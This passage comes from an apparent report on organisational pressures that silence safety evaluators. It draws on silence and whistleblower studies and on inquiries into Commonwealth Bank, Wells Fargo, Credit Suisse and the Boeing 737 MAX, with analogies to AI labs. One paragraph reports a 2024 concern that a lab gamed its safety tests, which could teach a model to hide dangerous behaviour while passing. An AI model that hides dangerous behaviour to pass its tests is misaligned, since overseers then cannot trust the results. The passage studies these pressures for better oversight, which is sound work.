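The restaurant result alone could have an innocent explanation, such as weaker employees complaining more or making poor complaints. The written cases make that less likely to be the full explanation, because the experimenter made up the employee, so the manager had no history with them. The readers risked little by being generous to an imaginary subordinate, yet they still rated the challenger lower.

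A red status challenges existing plans about as clearly as an employee can. Unlike restaurant staff, evaluators are employed to find problems, so managers might take their objections less personally. But a manager who accepts in principle that evaluators should object may still find a particular evaluator difficult, especially nine days before a launch. Burris did not study people whose job is to check others' work, so his experiments don't show how much that role protects them.

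The penalty he found is also hard to prove in any single case. No one has been dismissed or demoted, and a manager who gives an evaluator a slightly lower rating for "working with others" may honestly believe that it has nothing to do with the warning. But colleagues can see who gets promoted, and they all have more to lose by sending a red warning themselves.

### What employees say about keeping quiet

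In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees about concerns they had not raised. The employees were recruited from part-time MBA classes and worked in fields such as consulting, financial services and advertising. Psych Safety's summary of the paper reports that 34 of the 40 had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

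The 85 per cent is the share of people who had withheld at least one concern, so it doesn't show how many concerns go unreported. Someone who had raised fifty concerns and withheld one would be among the 34. The sample was also small and unusual. People who attend business school in the evenings may think about promotion more than most, or may be more willing to discuss their employer with a researcher.

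Milliken and colleagues report that people most often kept quiet because they feared being labelled a troublemaker, or something similar, and damaging relationships they valued. Both can happen without any formal punishment. The most common unspoken concern was the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor, which 37.5 per cent had withheld. AI evaluators can face the same problem, because a finding that a model's safeguards fail is also a finding about the people who built them, and the evaluator may be on friendly terms with those people.

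Employees also keep quiet because they expect nothing to change. *Sounds of Silence*, an article from New York University's Stern School of Business, describes this belief as common, along with the belief that speaking up will bring trouble. It cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. The team lead in the invented case is at roughly the same level as these supervisors.

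Morrison, See and Pan later studied the sense of having little power through a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. According to NYU Stern, a main conclusion was that employees who feel they have little power relative to others at work are more likely to stay silent. The experiment makes it less likely that the link only reflects how pessimistic people answer surveys. The finding helps explain why a respected expert evaluator might still keep quiet if the product team's executives decide what happens to the model.

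*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) covers a study, made public in March 2024, that the company Gladstone AI did for the US State Department. Its researchers spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Some employees privately described weak security, poor containment or a reluctance to let safety slow the work. Many of those who shared concerns feared they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public, much as an evaluator might stay quiet about one model to keep goodwill for the next.

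One person with direct knowledge of an unnamed company also thought the company was gaming its safety tests. The concern was that developers who know the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, which may teach the model to hide dangerous behaviour without removing it. An evaluator could then honestly report that an unsafe model is safe.

These interviews record what some people feared in 2024 but do not show how many shared those fears. Gladstone did not name the speakers or their companies. Its chief executive described the project as a clearing house for the concerns of worried researchers, so people who were content with their employer's safety work had less reason to use it.

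### What happened to people who spoke up

Studies of whistleblowers report much harsher consequences than a low performance rating. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82 per cent of the cases where the researchers could identify an employee who had exposed the fraud, that employee lost the job, quit under duress or ended up with significantly altered responsibilities.

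*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a broader range of wrongdoing to help governments design a reporting office for AI. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with fraud and safety violations the most common kinds of wrongdoing. The researchers spent one and a half to three hours on each case, going through interviews, news reports and academic sources.

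They found that 17 of the 30 people clearly suffered retaliation and that the sources were unclear about another three, which gives a range of 57 to 67 per cent. Harassment was the most common form, at 27 to 37 per cent, followed by unjust dismissal at 20 to 30 per cent. Four people received death threats. Speaking up damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent, made little or no difference to 23 to 40 per cent, and helped 17 to 30 per cent.

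These people reported despite strong reasons not to. At least 43 per cent of them feared retaliation, at least 47 per cent worried about social consequences, and at least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. Moral concern at least partly motivated 87 per cent. In terms of the decision rule, they valued preventing the harm highly enough to outweigh serious drawbacks and a low chance of success. An organisation that relies on such people will receive reports only from those with an unusually strong conscience.

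Most of these whistleblowers, however, had gone much further than an evaluator who files a red status as part of an assigned task. Half took their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83 per cent had gone outside by their last. The retaliation figures therefore apply to a later and more hostile stage than an ordinary safety report. Some internal reports become public disputes, usually after managers have ignored them, and an evaluator may reasonably consider that possibility before sending the first one.

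### Who is missing from the numbers

The way researchers find whistleblowers probably inflates the retaliation rate. Journalists have little to write about when a company thanks an employee and fixes the problem, while a dismissal or a death threat can put someone on a list of notable cases. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous cases and includes only people whose reports succeeded. They wanted to include failed reports and unreported wrongdoing, but such cases rarely become public.

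An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that 1,000 employees report serious problems and 100 of them suffer retaliation. If one in ten of the retaliation cases becomes public, but only one in 150 of the others, the public would know of 16 cases, ten of them involving retaliation. A researcher who studied those 16 would find a retaliation rate of 63 per cent, within Beri and Baker's range, when the true rate was 10 per cent. In reality the rate might be far above 10 per cent, but researchers cannot determine it from famous cases.

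Evaluators learn about retaliation from the same famous cases. Someone who has read about ten ruined careers but never heard of the 894 reports that ended uneventfully will expect worse retaliation than the average reporter faces, and may therefore stay silent. A company with a good record could correct this impression by publishing what happened after past warnings, if the people who sent them agreed.

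Collections of whistleblower cases can also understate retaliation, because they leave out employees who stayed silent, who may have been the ones expecting the worst. Those who did speak up may have had savings, another job offer or a sympathetic boss, so the silent employees might have fared worse if they had reported too.

Staff surveys can undercount people who fear retaliation, because those people may be less likely to answer. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 safety staff fear retaliation, and that half of them answer the survey, along with 90 per cent of the other 60. The company receives 74 replies, 20 of them from people who are afraid, and reports that 27 per cent of staff fear retaliation when the true figure is 40 per cent. The problem applies to any employer that surveys the staff who check its products, including Boeing. It surveyed employees who certify aircraft on the regulator's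 behalf about undue pressure, meaning interference by the manufacturer in their work.

An outside body can run the survey and promise anonymity, which should persuade some staff to reply who otherwise wouldn't. The promise helps less in a team of six, where job title and length of service may be enough to identify a respondent.

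## Banking conduct reviews on pay, silence and edited risk reports

In reports published between 2017 and 2021, investigators of three bank scandals traced how far warnings had gone towards the board. At each bank, people below board level could see the danger before it became public.

Australia's banking regulator, APRA, set up a panel in August 2017 after Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest lender, was sued for repeatedly breaking anti-money-laundering law. The panel's report, *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), concentrated on the previous five years. In the United States, retail staff at Wells Fargo had opened accounts without customers' permission, and four of the bank's directors oversaw the investigation behind its *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (Wells Fargo, 2017). The Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5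 billion when Archegos, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune, defaulted in March 2021. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2021) spent three months investigating the loss for a committee of the bank's board.

### Three red audits at Commonwealth Bank

Internal auditors at Commonwealth Bank labelled their most serious findings Red. In 2013, 2015 and September 2016, they issued Red reports on the bank's defences against money laundering. In the second report, they noted that there had been no progress on an issue from 2013 because nobody owned the processes involved. In the third, they wrote that the group had been "slow to address many of the previously identified issues".

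The auditors had plainly reported a red status three times. Yet Laker and colleagues found that the directors on the board's audit committee did not routinely receive Red reports and that, apart from the chair, hardly any of them asked for one. They relied on the auditors' summary instead. The managers responsible for the failings did not have to appear before the committee, and the directors got no regular figures on how often deadlines for fixing problems had slipped. Directors and executives still told the panel that the bank's governance was very effective, and some called the audit committee "slick" and "world class".

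The board also had a risk committee that monitored the bank's overall exposure. The audit committee discussed the 2015 Red report that August but did not formally refer the matter to the risk committee. The risk committee's papers did not reflect the seriousness of the matter until November 2016. Risk committee members who were not also on the audit committee could not remember receiving any of the Red reports on money laundering.

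The usual explanations fit this case poorly, because the auditors spoke up and no executive formally overruled them. Managers drew up action plans, which let everyone say the matter was in hand, but the plans ran late or did not work. Protecting the auditors from retaliation would have changed little, because they were already reporting. It might have helped more if directors had questioned the responsible managers in person, which the panel described as normal practice at comparable banks.

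### Speaking up without a result

In 2014 Commonwealth Bank began a campaign called SpeakUP to make it easier to raise concerns, and staff later told the panel's focus groups that they felt safe reporting problems. The number of issues that staff and auditors identified rose by 24 per cent in 2016, probably because of the campaign. But over the three years to June 2017, the time the bank took to resolve its more serious issues rose from 200 to 275 days.

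In terms of the evaluator's decision rule, the campaign made reporting less burdensome but did little to raise the chance that a report would prevent harm. Staff noticed this, and people in the focus groups said colleagues tended not to ask for money to manage a risk, because staff were too busy to carry out the work and earlier requests had produced no result. Laker and colleagues described a "learned helplessness" among employees who saw issues go unresolved.

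Confidence also varied with rank. In the panel's staff survey, 95 per cent of executive general managers, some of the bank's most senior staff, believed the bank would protect them if they reported misconduct or a risk through a confidential channel. The figure for middle managers was 68 per cent. Executives who judge such a channel by their own confidence in it will probably overrate it.

Managers had also wrongly marked some problems in the backlog as finished. Auditors checked the issues that business units had closed in the first half of 2016 and found that 12 per cent still posed some of the original risk. An earlier check on money-laundering controls found the same fault in four issues out of five. A closed issue is a green status, so these were watermelon reports, even if the managers who closed them believed the work was done.

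One case concerned insurance that repaid a customer's debt if the customer fell ill or lost a job. In April 2015 auditors found that the bank had sold this insurance to about 64,000 credit card applicants who were already unemployed and could not claim for losing a job. The bank told branch and telephone staff to ask customers whether they were employed, but for online sales it only added fine print. The audit committee heard in February 2016 that the issue was closed. Eighteen months later the securities regulator announced that the bank would refund more than A$10 million to 65,000 customers.

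An executive told the panel that the delay came largely from a disagreement between the unit that issued the insurance and the unit that sold it. The bank's executive committee had no mandate to decide between them and was reluctant to force an agreement, so the auditors' finding lost its effect without anyone having to suppress it.

### Which problems got money

Commonwealth Bank almost always funded projects that addressed "high rated" risks, but it made no general provision for medium ones. A problem usually became high rated after an adverse finding by auditors or the regulator, APRA. One interviewee told Laker and colleagues that a business unit would not have approved the spending without the "ammunition" of the regulator's letters. Finance staff reviewing one set of proposals asked whether the bank had ever paid a fine over the problem.

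An amber rating brought no money, so a manager who wanted a fix had a reason to exaggerate and rate the problem red, or to wait until it got worse. The panel did not report finding such exaggeration, but it did find a backlog of 27 risk and compliance projects, several described as "must have", some of which dated from 2014.

In 2015 the bank had taken on more projects than it could manage, so executives looked for some to postpone. Among compliance projects, they chose those that had no fixed deadline in the near future or whose deadline was likely to move. An AI company that set priorities this way would favour a launch, which usually has a date, over an extra round of testing, which often has none.

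### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo the pressure came from daily targets. The retail division judged branches by how many products they sold, such as current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards, and expected that number to grow every year. Employees called the targets "50/50 plans" because the division's leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Managers received frequent rankings of their sales, and some bankers got several calls a day about their progress. In early 2012 a banker who averaged nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800.

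Shearman & Sterling, an outside law firm hired by Wells Fargo's directors for their investigation, reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had lost or left their jobs over sales misconduct. These employees often blamed pressure to meet targets but seldom mentioned bonuses. Their accounts may be partly self-serving, since blaming a manager is easier than admitting to wanting money, but the directors found other evidence that supported them. Staff feared criticism or dismissal if they missed their targets, and saw colleagues with high sales get promoted. If AI companies are similar, removing a launch bonus may leave stronger pressures in place, such as fear of dismissal and hope of promotion.

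People inside the bank had linked its sales incentives to misconduct early on. In 2004 an internal investigator recorded that cases of staff manipulating sales figures had grown from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680. The same year Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the whole retail division, wrote to a colleague that paying bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". By 2012 several regional leaders were telling her team that the targets produced accounts customers did not want.

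Her team mostly took these objections as attempts to get easier targets or as excuses for poor management. The suspicion was plausible, because a regional leader's results did look better when the target was lower. But it let the division's leaders dismiss an accurate warning without examining it. Executives who think every team asks for more time could dismiss safety evaluators' requests for more testing in the same way.

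The division tried to measure quality as well as volume. It tracked how many new accounts received a real deposit, and gave employees credit for a sale only if the account received one. Some employees then moved a customer's money into a new account, or briefly deposited their own, to make the sale count. A consultant later identified about 1.5 million accounts that might have involved this practice and that customers might not have authorised. This is Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem with the further difficulty that staff could fake the new measure too.

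They also interfered with customer surveys, some by entering false telephone numbers so that the bank could not survey dissatisfied customers. In an email in May 2015, the chief executive, John Stumpf, attributed about two thirds of the dismissals to employees gaming the monitoring, for example by changing telephone numbers. He treated this as reassuring, but it should have worried him because he relied on good survey results as evidence that Tolstedt ran the division well.

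### What Wells Fargo's directors heard

Wells Fargo's directors pieced together who had learned what about dismissals for sales misconduct:

| Date | Audience | Information received |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | Chief executive | About 1,000 dismissals a year, or 1 per cent of the division's staff |
| May 2015 | Board's risk committee | 230 dismissals, without the division-wide total it had requested |
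| May 2016 | Board's audit committee | 1,327 dismissals in 2014 and 960 in 2015 |
| September 2016 | Full board | About 5,300 dismissals between January 2011 and March 2016 |

In 2013, Stumpf took an alarming figure as good news. He reasoned that if the bank dismissed 1 per cent of the division's staff, the other 99 per cent were behaving properly. Matthew Raphaelson, who set the sales targets, thought a similar figure suggested that employees were more ethical than the general public. Both overlooked that the figure counted only people the bank had caught. It was also a yearly figure in a division with high staff turnover, so the share of people involved grew over time. Protecting whistleblowers would not have corrected this misreading.

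In 2015, someone removed the total number of dismissals from a presentation before it went to the directors on the risk committee. Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail division's risk officer, had challenged the investigators' data on dismissals. She had been disputing the wording of internal reports since late 2011. She once told the head of corporate security that his account made the problem sound "so much worse than it is". On another occasion she preferred to give management's risk committee some information orally, because regulators would be able to read the slides.

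Russ Anderson was control staff, but she reported directly to Tolstedt, whose division she was supposed to check. She also helped build better systems for detecting misconduct, so she was not simply indifferent to it. The directors thought that she and Tolstedt had probably withheld the figures so they could deal with the problem in their own way. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice, so that motive is uncertain. But it is plausible, and it means that someone can soften a report while sincerely intending to fix the problem.

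Ordinary business language also helped obscure the problem. Executives in the division called unwanted accounts "slippage", as a shop might describe returned goods. When management's risk committee asked about sales pressure in September 2012, Raphaelson's presentation described a "product/customer mismatch" within acceptable limits. The written version did not mention unauthorised accounts.

The clearest example of a manager punishing candour also came that month. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast region, had told the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, that the targets were unrealistic. Tolstedt called Stevens, told her to stop talking to Loughlin and said she needed to "toe the line". Loughlin thought the instruction was ridiculous and encouraged Stevens to keep calling him, but Tolstedt was still her boss.

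The directors' account of their own role deserves more suspicion. Enrique Hernandez, one of the four who oversaw the investigation, chaired the risk committee that had received the figure of 230. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called the inquiry nominally independent but "in-house". The directors published their report two weeks before a shareholders' meeting, and a leading adviser to investors had recommended voting against all four of them. *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (Bloxham, 2017) argued that the report largely ignored the board's central part in the scandal.

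The directors conceded that they should have demanded more detailed plans from managers and pressed harder for Tolstedt's removal. They said the board first learned of the 5,300 dismissals in September 2016. That is true of the full total, but the board's audit committee had learned of almost 2,300 of them in May. The emails about editing and silencing are stronger evidence than the directors' conclusions about who was to blame.

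### Risk officers who could not insist

Loughlin had worried about sales pressure since at least 2012, but he did not report it to the board as a significant risk until early 2014, after a newspaper had exposed the practices. In between, he asked the retail division for a presentation, found it unsatisfactory, and postponed another on staff turnover when Tolstedt objected. He also encouraged her to learn from European banks. Each step was defensible, but together they took more than a year. In his own performance review for 2013, he wrote that he "should have pushed harder".

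Wells Fargo let each division run its own affairs, including most of its own risk management, and Loughlin could not order a division to change. He could bypass Tolstedt and go to the chief executive or the board, and eventually did. That meant challenging a successful colleague whom the chief executive had called the "best banker in America".

Credit Suisse had a similar imbalance between the people who earned money and those who checked the risk. Archegos was a client of its prime services business, which lends to hedge funds and similar investors and handles their trades. According to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster*, the central lesson was that this business feared losing a client more than the risk the client brought. The risk department was not tough enough to stop it. Two people jointly headed the business, and each believed the other was running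 the relevant part.

Banks limit how much they could lose on one client, much as an AI company's safety framework sets a threshold for a dangerous capability. A computer can detect a breach of the limit, so nobody needs courage to report a red status. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos* reports that the bank's systems identified the risks but the prime services unit "systematically ignored" them. In the days before Archegos collapsed, the bank returned $2.4 billion of the collateral that protected it against a default.

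*What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?* (Moharkan, 2021) reports that the investigators blamed both the business and the risk department for failing to control breaches of limits. *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss* (Hetzner, 2021) reports that senior managers did not know how much the bank had at stake with Archegos until the collapse. Automatic alerts had removed the career risk of raising an alarm, but people still had to decide how to respond. An AI company that relies on fixed thresholds would need to specify who must respond to a breach and how soon.

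This inquiry also began inside the bank. The article *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* criticised the law firm for largely validating the bank's initial response. But British and American regulators investigated too and were just as critical of how the bank ran prime services, so the main findings do not depend on the bank's own account. The British regulator added that executives in London had passed their responsibilities to American colleagues through a service agreement.

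### Bonuses before and after the scandal

From 2015, Commonwealth Bank tied bonuses to how well employees handled risk, in order to discourage carelessness. Managers rated each employee who was eligible for a bonus. An employee who failed to meet the standard lost the whole bonus, and one who only partly met it could lose some of the bonus, at the manager's discretion.

Managers seldom used that discretion. In the year to mid-2016, 738 employees only partly met the standard. Of these, 457 lost none of their bonus and another 207 lost a tenth of it or less. Laker and colleagues found that no general manager or more senior executive rated "partially met" lost any money that year, although auditors and regulators were repeatedly reporting weak controls.

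In early August 2017, the board's pay committee planned modest cuts for the top executives over several failings, including the money-laundering controls. The chief executive would still have received a short-term bonus worth about 85 per cent of salary. Then the lawsuit over money laundering became public, and the board cut the bonuses to zero, a step it had not taken after three Red reports. The panel concluded that the committee had already known enough about the weak controls to make deeper cuts.

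In 2016 shareholders rejected the bank's pay report. They complained that bonuses did not reflect the consequences of risk failures, but also that non-financial measures counted for too much. The bank then raised the weight of financial results in short-term bonuses from 40 to 60 per cent for the chief executive and from 25 to 30 per cent for the chief risk officer. A board that wants to pay its control staff for candour may therefore have to defend the decision to its investors.

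The other two banks also imposed their heaviest penalties after the damage was public. Credit Suisse recouped about $70 million in pay, Bloomberg reported, and removed nine executives. Wells Fargo took back or cancelled more than $180 million and dismissed Russ Anderson and three other senior officers in February 2017. It treated leaders more favourably if they had challenged the targets in good faith, but it did so more than four years after Tolstedt's call to Stevens. Rules that delay or reclaim bankers' pay are meant to make executives consider such penalties before they act.

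Of the four pressures, rewriting and threats to careers are most clearly documented at Wells Fargo. Laker and colleagues looked for rewriting at Commonwealth Bank and found particular cases but no systematic problem. In one case, an update to the audit committee included essentially only the good parts of an outside review. In another, the risk committee learned of gaps in the bank's controls but was also assured, based on a single example, that the process was largely working. Weak penalties and poor follow-up explain more of what went wrong at Commonwealth Bank than rewriting does. At Credit Suisse the dominant pressure was the wish to keep a client, which is more like an AI company's fear of losing customers to a rival than the pull of a personal bonus.

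### Where banks and AI companies differ

All three inquiries began with a failure, but there is some evidence from outside the scandals. APRA reviewed pay at a sample of large financial institutions and found that they rarely cut individual executives' pay over risk, while lower-ranking employees lost money more regularly, so on pay, at least, Commonwealth Bank was not unusual. The panel thought other banks' audit committees were more demanding, but it drew its picture of good practice partly from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, which had worked on the inquiry and advises on such practices.

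The warnings are easier to find in hindsight. By early 2018 the bank's risk system held around 3,000 issues and 9,000 incidents, and a director in 2015 could not have known that the insurance finding would end in a public refund. The response to the money-laundering reports is harder to excuse, because they carried the highest rating, covered the same subject and repeated the complaint that earlier fixes had failed.

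Commonwealth Bank paid more attention to financial risks, which it could measure, than to compliance and the treatment of customers. Some staff assumed that the controls in those areas were sound because losses had been low. An AI company whose models have never caused a disaster could make the same mistake. But better measurement would not have been enough at Credit Suisse, because its exposure to Archegos was financial and its systems had identified the danger.

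The larger difference is that most AI companies have no regulator with powers over their safety decisions comparable to APRA's over Commonwealth Bank. The bank's board began to receive regular reports on long-unresolved issues only after APRA criticised the bank in December 2015. After the inquiry, APRA made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital, as Bloomberg reported in *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). An outside firm then published 13 reports on the bank's progress, and Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced that it had completed its repair plan. Without a comparable regulator, evaluators at AI companies lack the "ammunition" that helped risk staff at the bank.

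An AI company's directors could read every top-level safety finding in full, because a company that releases a few major models a year produces far fewer of them than a bank with thousands of open issues. Commonwealth Bank's audit committee had started to receive every Red report in full by the time of the panel's 2018 report.

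## Aircraft certification inquiries on schedule pressure

Under an arrangement called delegated certification, more than 1,000 Boeing employees approve parts of aircraft designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new aircraft before it can carry passengers. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and led investigators to ask what those employees had known and whom they had told.

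### Working for Boeing and the regulator

The FAA delegates because it does not have enough staff to review every new Boeing design in full, as Stars and Stripes (2021) reported. Congress first allowed it to do so in the 1920s, and a 2005 rule expanded its power to give the authority to a whole company. Boeing received that authority in 2009. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which outside and government experts completed in February 2024, describes the rules and how Boeing applied them. In outline, the system works like this:

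1. Boeing's programme managers set the dates for the first flight, the certificate and the first delivery.
2. Boeing chooses employees to join its certifying unit, and the FAA oversees the unit.
3. An engineer in the unit checks a design or witnesses a test, and decides on the FAA's behalf whether it meets the rules.
4. When making that decision, the engineer is legally distinct from Boeing, which must not interfere.
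5. The engineer's supervisor at Boeing controls the engineer's pay and career path, and also takes part in the annual review of the engineer's certification work.

The engineer therefore answers to the FAA for each approval and to Boeing for almost everything else. Before the FAA certified the MAX, its investigations had already found Boeing employees promoting the company's interests when they should have been representing the regulator. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the people in the unit's top two jobs would not advocate for the company.

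### A million dollars per aircraft

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and chose to put new engines on the existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft. An industry analyst estimated in 2011 that the new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what followed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Partisanship may have affected how the staff divided the blame, but much of their evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, contracts and managers.

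Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called it an "excitement generator" and told the investigators that one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the work of retesting the aircraft's electronics to save money. After the first flight in 2016, it gave Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. Teal also approved key design decisions, and at the time he had a direct financial reason to avoid delay. Boeing has since added product safety to its executives' bonus formula.

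The programme also aimed to spare existing 737 pilots from simulator training, which would have taken airlines time and money. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Any employee who concluded that the MAX needed simulator training would have known, or soon learned, how much that conclusion could cost the company.

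Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA provisionally agreed. The month after the FAA's decision, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping develop the lighter training. In March 2017 the chief technical pilot wrote that Boeing "will not allow" a simulator requirement and would confront any regulator who tried to impose one. Boeing had promised customers the lighter training before the evidence was complete, so anyone who later found a reason for more training was putting a sale at risk.

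### Questions about one sensor

The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Before both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the software, which repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

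Boeing employees had raised several of the relevant problems during development:

| Date | Concern | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | An engineer asked for a computed check on the airspeed reading, as on Boeing's 787 | Managers refused because of the cost and the risk of triggering simulator training |
| December 2015 | A certifying engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor |
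| June 2016 | After a test flight, a certifying engineer raised the effect of faulty sensor readings on MCAS | Colleagues, especially test pilots, discounted the concern |
| June 2016 | Another engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue | A colleague thought it was not, although a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim |

The first engineer's request was openly refused because of cost. The other three concerns are harder to classify, because they began as questions to colleagues and ended when someone answered. Nobody needed to threaten the person asking. An unsure engineer who hears from an experienced test pilot that a problem is manageable may sincerely lower their estimate of the danger, which is *p* in the decision rule. The answers were wrong, but engineers ordinarily settle technical doubts this way.

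In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated without reason, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, and at least four certifying engineers knew about it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to. They may have kept quiet out of fear, or out of a habit of sending a regulator only what it requires.

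Boeing employees began softening their description of MCAS before the tests were complete. At a June 2013 meeting, they worried that presenting it as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system. A certifying engineer agreed. The description was arguably accurate, and it made the FAA less likely to look closely. An AI company whose safety framework requires full testing only for new models would have a similar reason to call its next model an update.

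In March 2016 Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The programme's engineers knew that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, and that the test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to it. Teal, the engineer in charge, told investigators that he knew none of this when he approved the change. He said he had relied on the engineers, none of whom he directly supervised.

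### A warning that reached every director

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory near Seattle that assembled the 737 MAX, emailed the head of the 737 programme about exhausted workers and falling quality. He wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and recommended a temporary halt to production. When they met in July, Pierson pointed out that the armed forces would stop work over such problems. By his account, the programme head replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Boeing continued to increase production.

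Pierson retired, and after the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and then to Boeing's lawyers. On 19 February 2019 he sent a letter to every member of the board. He says no director replied. The second crash came 19 days later, and Boeing did not slow production until April. Muilenburg later testified that the company had examined Pierson's concerns, added quality checks and reported back to him, but Pierson denies that it reported back.

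The committee found no evidence that the factory problems contributed to either crash, so Pierson's letters should not count as a correct prediction. They do test the idea of giving directors warnings in full, which seems attractive after the Commonwealth Bank case. Pierson wrote directly to all of the directors. This keeps managers from softening a warning, but someone on the board also has to be responsible for answering it.

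### Two hundred people under pressure

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its certifying staff about undue pressure. Of the more than 520 people who responded, 39 per cent, or about 200, said they had experienced it, and four fifths of that group had encountered more than one such situation. Twenty-nine per cent were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. In their comments, staff mentioned heavy workloads, schedules, and confusion between their roles as certifiers and as Boeing's technical experts.

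When members of Congress asked Muilenburg about the 39 per cent, he stressed that 97 per cent of employees understood the process for reporting undue pressure. Both figures can be right, because an employee who knows how to report pressure can still worry about the manager who will hear of it.

The survey has limits as evidence about the MAX. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* reports that it covered staff working on a range of airliners, so the rate on the MAX programme could have been higher or lower. It recorded what employees perceived, and some may have counted an ordinary argument with a manager as pressure. Frightened employees may also have been less likely to answer. There is no comparable figure for another manufacturer, because the committee examined only Boeing's certifying unit. Congress obtained the results from an individual, not from the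 documents Boeing formally handed over, so an outsider relying on the company's disclosures would not have seen them.

The problem continued after the crashes. Aviación al Día's *FAA Probing Whether Boeing Employees Being Pressured* (2021) reported that the FAA surveyed Boeing employees again between May and July 2021, and 35 per cent of those interviewed raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. The FAA told Boeing that the company's culture appeared to hamper certifying staff from communicating openly with the regulator. Boeing replied that it took the matter seriously and was working to ensure the staff's independence. The earlier figure was 39 per cent, but the two surveys asked about different things, so the fall does not show improvement.

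### Promises of non-retaliation

By the time the FAA's expert panel began work in March 2023, Boeing had opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up, separated the management of its certifying unit from the design engineers, and appointed an ombudsperson to advise certifying staff. The panel, which Congress had ordered in a 2020 law, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA.

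The panel found that the reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings the company uses to choose whom to furlough first. Some certifying staff said their bosses treated them differently after they raised concerns, or changed their assignments without their asking. One would expect such subtle penalties from Burris's experiments.

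Many of the remaining weaknesses came from who handled reports. Managers who decided pay and promotions might also have to investigate complaints from their own reporting chain. Employees did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their own manager, but managers did not consistently enter these reports into the company's safety system. People who filed reports did not always learn the outcome. Some certifying engineers had new supervisors on the organisation chart but in practice still reported to the old ones.

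The panel found that some interviewees distrusted the promises, but it did not publish how many. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel asked Boeing for figures on whether its reforms to the certifying unit were working, but Boeing did not supply any.

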